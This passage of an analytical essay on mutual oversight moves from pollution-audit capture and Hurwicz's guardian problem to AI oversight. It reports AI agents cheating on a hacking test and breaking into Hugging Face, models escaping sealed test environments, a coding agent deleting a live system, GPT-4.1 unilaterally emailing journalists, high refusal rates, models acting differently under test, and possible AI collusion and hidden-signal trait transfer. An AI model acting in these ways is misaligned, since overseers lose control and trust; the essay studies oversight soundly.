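3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

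Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules and found that many of the auditors' reports were false. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded it, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors most often reported readings just below the limit.

| | Old rules | Reformed rules |
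|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just inside the limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly called legal | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the factory wasn't their employer, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

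The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues argue that honest reports gave a reason to clean up only to the factories that the regulator was likely to punish. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

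Because the four changes were tested together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also reinforce one another. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and without random assignment, they would still compete for customers who want lenient auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

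The result supports one part of the case for mutual oversight and weakens another. Having many competing monitors gave no protection while the factories were their customers, because competition rewarded the most obliging. A second set of monitors made them honest, together with a central body that held the money and assigned monitors by lot. Plans to have private auditors check DNA companies must also settle who hires the auditor, and a company that hires its own is likely to get a favorable report.

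### Seats without power

Companies can weaken monitors without paying them, by sitting on committees with them. In multi-stakeholder initiatives, companies, campaigners and sometimes governments jointly write standards for an industry such as coffee, palm oil or toys, and arrange checks on whether members follow them. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a report by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at a Harvard Law School clinic, reviews 40 of these initiatives, which together have more than 10,000 member companies.

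Of the initiatives that publish who runs them, 98% include both industry and campaigners. Only 13% include the people the standards are meant to protect, such as farm workers, and those people do not hold a majority in any initiative. Campaigners usually need the companies' votes to change anything, and they have less money to spend on years of meetings. Most of the initiatives do not require unannounced audits. Factories have collapsed or caught fire after auditors inspected them, and members have sometimes left an initiative because they disliked a finding.

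MSI Integrity's review of multi-stakeholder initiatives concludes that "this grand experiment has failed". A reply in *Rethinking MSIs*, a series from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, disputes this. The review has stronger evidence on the initiatives' procedures than on their results, which few initiatives have measured. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people concerned in the previous five years. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that the initiatives protect workers, but it cannot show that workers would have been better off without them.

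In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the campaigners on these boards have a seat but no right to sue. MSI Integrity points to newer, worker-run schemes with legally enforceable standards.

Citizens' committees have the same problem on a smaller scale. Members need time and social standing, and the local elite has the most of both. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that public-interest groups can also become oligarchies. The elite dominated the road meetings on Java, and the comment forms helped only when they bypassed the neighbourhood heads.

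### Inspectors who will swap places

Rivals who inspect each other in turn can trade favours, even though they might seem harder to capture than campaigners because each gains when the other is caught. Suppose a harsh report costs the laboratory that receives it $100,000 and brings the rival who wrote it $20,000 in extra business. If two laboratories inspect each other every year, each has a net loss of $80,000 a year when both are harsh and no loss when both are lenient. Repeated contact lets them keep up this leniency, which harms the public, although it can also let an agency and a firm cooperate for the public's benefit.

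Drawing inspectors by lot makes it harder for two laboratories to keep a bargain to go easy on each other. Among 20 laboratories, the one you spared has only a one in 19 chance of inspecting you next year. Leniency could still become the custom of the whole group, as it can in any profession whose members dislike reporting colleagues. A danger that the inspectors share discourages leniency, as it did among the American nuclear operators in INPO.

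### Openness rules in strong hands

A law that gives everyone access to information can still end up serving the powerful. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agency records. Pozen (2018) argues in *Transparency's Ideological Drift* that such laws began as tools of progressive reform and now often help those who want less regulation, partly because companies have captured them. He also says in a Columbia Law School interview, *Transparency Laws’ Ideological Drift*, that various forces have pushed the laws away from their original goals.

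The campaign group Americans for Prosperity cites a study in which businesses made 39% of information requests and law firms nearly 17%, while non-profits and universities together made 12%. According to The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015), businesses use openness rules to learn what their competitors are doing, and those who lost a fight over a law use the rules to reopen that fight when officials put the law into practice.

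Mutual oversight depends on people who watch for their own reasons, and a company that asks for a rival's inspection records may uncover a real breach. But the Act opens the agency's files and not the company's. If answering requests took up a tenth of a small agency's staff, a company could weaken its inspectors just by filing requests. Pozen thinks the most basic cause of the drift is that each new openness rule does less good than the last while adding to the strain on agencies. The Regulatory Review's *The Changing Meaning of Transparency* (2018) describes his remedy as combining openness with stronger enforcement and more funding.

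### Who guards the guardians?

Every remedy so far adds someone else who might be captured. In Gujarat, nobody checked the engineers who checked the auditors. The economist Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The question goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could keep his wife faithful by putting guards on her, since the guards could not be trusted either. If every guard needs another guard, no finite number of guards is enough.

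Hurwicz suggests arranging the guards in a circle instead of a chain. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, though Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must actually make people honest.

That condition matters most, because nothing in the circle stops the three guards from sharing the treasure. If it is worth $900,000, each gets $300,000, and a guard who thinks only of money will expose the others only for a reward of more than $300,000. In a circle of ten, each share is $90,000, so a much smaller reward is enough, and ten people are less likely to keep a secret. But somebody outside the circle has to pay the reward and believe the guard who claims it.

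Hurwicz offers several candidates for that outsider. Some people are simply honest, and he thinks well-run societies try to make them judges. Voters can also dismiss an official who tolerates corruption, which gives the next one a selfish reason not to. Even without elections, ambition can lead officials to act against corruption. In one of his examples, officials took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed part of it to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting, and the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

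The sting worked because the people at the top had more to gain from exposing the scheme than from joining it. Hurwicz does not claim that this will always be so, and mentions Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively. Voters are an imperfect check too, because they have to hear about the corruption first and each has little reason to look for it.

### A captured part and a captured whole

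If some watchers will always be captured, the amount of damage each can do matters. Suppose each agency has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. One agency could watch all of a country's laboratories, five agencies could each watch a fifth of them, or all five could watch every laboratory.

| | One agency | Five agencies, a fifth each | Five agencies, each watching all |
|---|---|---|---|
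| Average share of laboratories without an honest watcher | 10% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Chance that some laboratory has no honest watcher | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Chance that no laboratory has an honest watcher | 10% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Dividing the territory among five agencies makes it very unlikely that every place goes unwatched, but four times as likely that some place does. For ordinary pollution or theft, where the harm grows with the number of places left unwatched, the divided system does as well on average as a single agency. It does worse against a germ that can escape from a single careless laboratory. Having all five agencies watch every laboratory protects against both kinds of harm, but it costs five times as much and exposes each laboratory's records to five sets of officials.

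The five agencies, like any group of watchers, must be independent, which they would not be if the same industry funded them all. Overlap helps only with noticing misuse, because one honest agency is enough for that. But if any of the five could issue a licence, a dishonest applicant would need to find only one captured agency.

A captured part is also easier to discover, because people can compare it with the rest. Duflo and colleagues could tell that Gujarat's auditors were lying only because other people had measured the same chimneys. If a country has only one agency, outsiders might still compare its figures with a neighbouring country's. A world authority would have no neighbour to compare it with, which is one reason its critics fear its capture would be permanent.

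## How much mutual oversight of AI exists today?

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and each has rivals who understand the work well enough to criticise it. This should make AI easier to monitor than a virus made at home. But most of the evidence is on the companies' own computers, so outsiders see only what a company agrees to show them unless an employee discloses more or a government requires it.

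In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were running inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had got into outside organisations' real systems.

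### Rivals test each other's models

A year before those incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, in which a version of Claude played users and invented difficult situations for four OpenAI models over more than a thousand long conversations. Another Claude model scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was judging.

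Anthropic's researchers found no model from Anthropic or OpenAI "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly at odds with its developers' intentions. But two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often helped with plainly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. They gave advice on buying nuclear materials, making bombs and attacking sporting events, usually after a simple, direct request. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models.

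OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at not revealing secret instructions, but that it was easier than o3 for users to talk out of its safeguards. On questions designed to get models to invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI wrote that AI companies should continue to "hold each other accountable".

Anthropic and OpenAI each published unflattering findings about the other, and Anthropic published a comparison that favoured a rival's model. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but their limited access was a greater weakness. Each tested only models that the public could already use, and Anthropic's testers could not read the private reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. Neither company could penalise the other except by embarrassing it.

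*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding successor. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes the deal as close but not signed. The deal would again cover only commercial models, and each company would promise not to keep the other's data.

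### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for other companies, gives three more reasons for evaluators to work inside AI companies. A model can do harm within the company before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

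Several companies gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also approved which non-public facts METR could include in the public report.

After the Hugging Face incident, outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

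In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic reached an arrangement with METR in October, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
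| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI picks the staff it can interview and can withhold information |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Nothing outside that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
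| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators are the strongest. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

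Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI as essential. That right lets readers see the gaps in the work but doesn't fill them, and some are large. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

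AI companies have secrets that deserve protection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* mentions a proposal to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but evaluators who work inside more than one company are best placed to notice that one company's precautions are worse than another's.

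The companies also choose their evaluators, which is how capture began among Gujarat's pollution auditors. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is already its business partner, to evaluate it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an evaluator, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators three levels of access. SecureBio, a non-profit on the lowest level, needs approval to publish and has a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will consider giving it more access after its current review.

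In Gujarat, a central fund paid the auditors and a lottery assigned them. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which non-profits would pay for evaluations with their own money, but Anthropic would still choose the evaluators.

### What employees can report

Embedded evaluators learn a good deal from talking with staff, so staff must feel safe talking to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who believe Balesni will see more personal risk in reporting a problem, which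 makes silence more likely in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger if their work includes assessing or managing the gravest risks. Other employees who report the same danger must rely on more general laws. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

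The Act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The definition of these incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might meet neither condition.

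European Union rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports from insiders, and since August 2026 EU law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act.

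These rules can reveal incidents that no outside test would find, but only if someone inside the company notices the incident and recognises that the law covers it. Regulators can also learn more by suing, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an evaluator could only ask for. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

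The public mostly depends on what developers publish about their own systems. Anthropic's Economic Index describes the kinds of work people give to Claude, and OpenAI publishes accounts of scams and propaganda campaigns it has shut down. No outsider could collect such data. But the developer chooses the period, the categories and the examples, and a reader cannot tell whether it has left out embarrassing cases. Public-records laws let residents request a police department's log of camera searches, but not a private company's chat records.

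### What outsiders can see without permission

Large data centres are hard to hide, and researchers can often estimate their size from their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. Rivals can use these estimates to check alarming rumours about how far ahead the other side is. The estimates can't show what the chips are computing, so they can't distinguish a site that serves chatbots from one that trains a weapon.

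Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose watching for the behaviour of AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear non-proliferation, and identified 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave. Three have priority:

- **Conversations that users publish.** The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
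- **Unexpected connections between computers.** An AI system that copied itself to new servers might leave traces in internet address records and in the certificate logs that also expose forged websites.
- **Gaps between words and deeds.** Investigators would compare what a system told its operators with what it actually did.

Bollinger and colleagues say that public evidence alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the most useful records, such as a company's internal logs, are private. They also claim that the three priorities can be pursued without anyone's cooperation, which seems too optimistic. They themselves rate the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections as low without a regulator's access, and only someone who can see a system's actions can compare them with what it says.

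Users can publish invented conversations or coax a model into saying something sinister, and they would not know to publish a conversation in which a model successfully deceived them. Agents that run entirely on their owner's computer leave even fewer traces.

Outsiders would more easily detect an agent that is simply careless. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage that made the failure obvious. They think the most immediate danger is of this ordinary kind, in which an organisation gives an agent a legitimate job, staff stop checking its work, and it gradually starts making decisions that nobody meant to delegate to it. They want an international network of monitors to watch for this, and think the most useful single step would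 be steady funding from outside the industry.

### Verifying an agreement between states

No treaty yet limits how states build advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could verify compliance with such a treaty. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a leading model. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work followed the rules and that no undeclared work was taking place in known or hidden data centres.

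Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, and argue that each could eventually verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chips | Chips keep a secure record of what they compute, for confidential analysis | A state has to trust the chips' makers, and may need to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
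| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers check the declared work | A cheat might devise code and data that pass the check |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a confidential programme | Fails if few people know, or all are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
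| Intelligence agencies | States spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The third layer audits the computing work that a data centre's owner declares. If the meters show enough electricity for 100 days of full use but the owner has declared only 70 days' work, the owner has to explain the other 30. To check the 70, inspectors repeat randomly chosen short stretches of the declared training on a small group of computers that both sides guard. If the results match, the work was probably what the owner said it was. Like random inspections of street cameras, this would catch widespread cheating much more easily than a few falsified stretches.

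The computers would do this without showing the inspectors the model, just as New START's inspectors counted warheads under cloth covers that hid their design. But each side has to trust the equipment. The host fears that a network tap will be used to steal its model, and the inspectors fear that the host has tampered with the tap.

If each of the six layers caught a given violation half the time, independently of the others, together they would catch it 98% of the time. But Baker and colleagues say that violators will probably be able to evade the first three until engineers make substantial progress. The other three, which rely on people, would catch it 87.5% of the time on the same assumption. In a dictatorship, fear would silence whistleblowers and interviewees, leaving only the spies, with a 50% chance of catching a violation.

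A treaty of this kind also does nothing about small-scale misuse, because someone can ask a released model for help with a pathogen without having a data centre of their own.

### Stopping the chips

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could itself concentrate power, especially if the same device can detect a violation and shut down a chip. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the verifiable street cameras, takes that idea further in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he proposes that industrial AI chips keep running only if three international bodies all sign an approval every week. One set of signatures would cover every chip in the world, so nobody could use the system to stop a rival's chips while running their own.

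Because all three must sign, any one of them could halt the world's AI industry. If each body independently had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing during a dispute, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 27%. Requiring two signatures out of three would cut it to about 3%, but then one body that saw a real emergency could not stop the chips alone. The lock would not show what the chips were doing, so the signatories would still need another way to learn when to refuse. It would not affect the chips that people already own unless someone replaced them.

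*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on sabotage instead of the signatures Buterin proposes. They argue that if one state came close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would stop it, first with covert interference in the training and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to make states hold back, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

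Deterrence by sabotage is a form of reciprocal accountability in which states spy on each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage them. It is attractive because it needs no treaty. But a training run that is about to produce something decisive may look just like any other, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. If a state had a 2% chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to win, it would have a 33% chance of making that mistake at least once in 20 years. The threat of sabotage also gives every state a reason to hide its data centres, which would make other kinds of monitoring harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what would provoke which response, and to build data centres away from cities. Both measures would limit the damage, but neither would help a government judge how close its rival was to winning.

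### Central powers

The European Commission has the widest central powers over AI companies in the West. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand access that an embedded evaluator has to negotiate. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, so the regime is not fully central.

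The AI Act may also fail to cover the setting in which the recent incidents happened. It exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If the exemption covers such tests, an invited evaluator might see more of the danger than the regulator.

The US government has mostly asked AI companies for promises. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*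 (2026)).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the AI companies intend to start theirs without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The new body would therefore start out closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care than to the nuclear industry's INPO, which was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

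| Who watches | What they can see | What they cannot see | Who can close the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | How released models behave in tests | Unreleased models and private reasoning | Either company |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and records within an agreed scope | Whatever the company excludes | The company |
| Employees | Their own team's work | Most other teams' work | The employer, within limits set by law |
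| Outside researchers | Buildings, published conversations, public internet records | Internal logs and what chips compute | Nobody directly, though AI that runs on private computers leaves less to see |
| Rival states | What their spies find, and large training runs if they ever agree on checks | Most small-scale use | The state under inspection |
| European Commission | Models and documents that it demands | Possibly, tests on unreleased models | Courts and lawmakers |

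### AIs that watch one another

All these monitors are slower than the systems they watch, and the researchers who investigated OpenAI already needed AI agents to get through the evidence. David Brin thinks the answer is to extend reciprocal accountability to the AIs themselves, which he proposed in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* and develops in his book *AIlien Minds* (2026).

Brin argues that people imagine AI in only three forms: as the obedient servant of a few companies or governments, as a swarm that copies itself everywhere, or as a single all-powerful mind. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. None of them includes rivals that can hold one another to account, so he wants to give each powerful AI a separate identity.

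In the WIRED version, every AI above a certain level would keep a "Soul Kernel", a kind of identity card stored in a specific piece of hardware. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and other AIs could contact the kernel to check who they were dealing with, and refuse to do business with an AI that had none. A weaker AI would need a stronger one to vouch for it. AIs that exposed another's wrongdoing would earn more memory or computing power. An AI that lost its kernel, perhaps after a court case, would have to find a new host that people trusted.

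Identity is necessary because accountability requires somebody to punish. If a program could commit fraud, delete itself and start again as a fresh copy, neither a bad reputation nor a fine would deter it. In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds* (2026), Brin posted Claude's summary of the book and called it accurate. According to that summary, once AIs have identities, they would test one another's claims in formal "disputation arenas", like the debates he proposed for the internet in 2000.

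A reader of Brin's blog asked what makes an AI an individual if it doesn't run on its own machine. Brin's answer is its kernel, but the kernel identifies only the AI's registration, so two AIs with separate kernels could still be copies of one model. Suppose ten AI monitors each have a 50% chance of noticing a misuse. If their mistakes are independent, at least one will notice 99.9% of the time. If they are copies that all miss the same misuses, the figure is 50%.

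Different models may share flaws too. In a May 2026 update to *AIlien Minds*, Brin himself mentions experiments in which models passed traits to new models through hidden signals in the training data, even when researchers had told them not to. An AI trained on a rival's output might inherit the fault it was supposed to report.

The AIs might also collude. Brin says that AIs already "collude and manipulate for advantage" when people let them act for themselves. He relies on rewards to make betrayal more attractive than cooperation, as Hurwicz did with guards who might share the treasure. But AIs might communicate in ways that people cannot follow, and they could agree to take turns reporting trivial offences to earn rewards and a reputation for vigilance.

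Rewards for reporting wrongdoing would also encourage false accusations. In the 2025 exchange of tests, Bowman and colleagues put models in fictional organisations where they could discover wrongdoing. In one test, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water during a drought, discovered that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much per person as the slums, and emailed the evidence to journalists. All the models occasionally did something like this, even without any reward for reporting. Bowman and colleagues worried that a model could misjudge the evidence, or that someone could deceive it into making an accusation.

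Brin argues against locking AIs up because some will eventually escape and become the ancestors of all later AIs. The same evolutionary reasoning applies to his own system. If AIs compete for computing power, those that cheat without getting caught will get more of it, and their successors may inherit that ability.

Brin's main sanction, refusing to do business, works on an AI that needs customers. It would do little against one that steals computing power, just as losing a reputation would do little to deter someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. To stop the theft, other AIs would have to find the thief and someone would have to shut down the machines it was using. Brin leaves the design of the police and courts to others. He wants people to keep some say over what counts as bad behaviour but expects AIs to do most of the detecting, and he ends the WIRED essay by admitting that he doesn't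 know whether his proposal will work.
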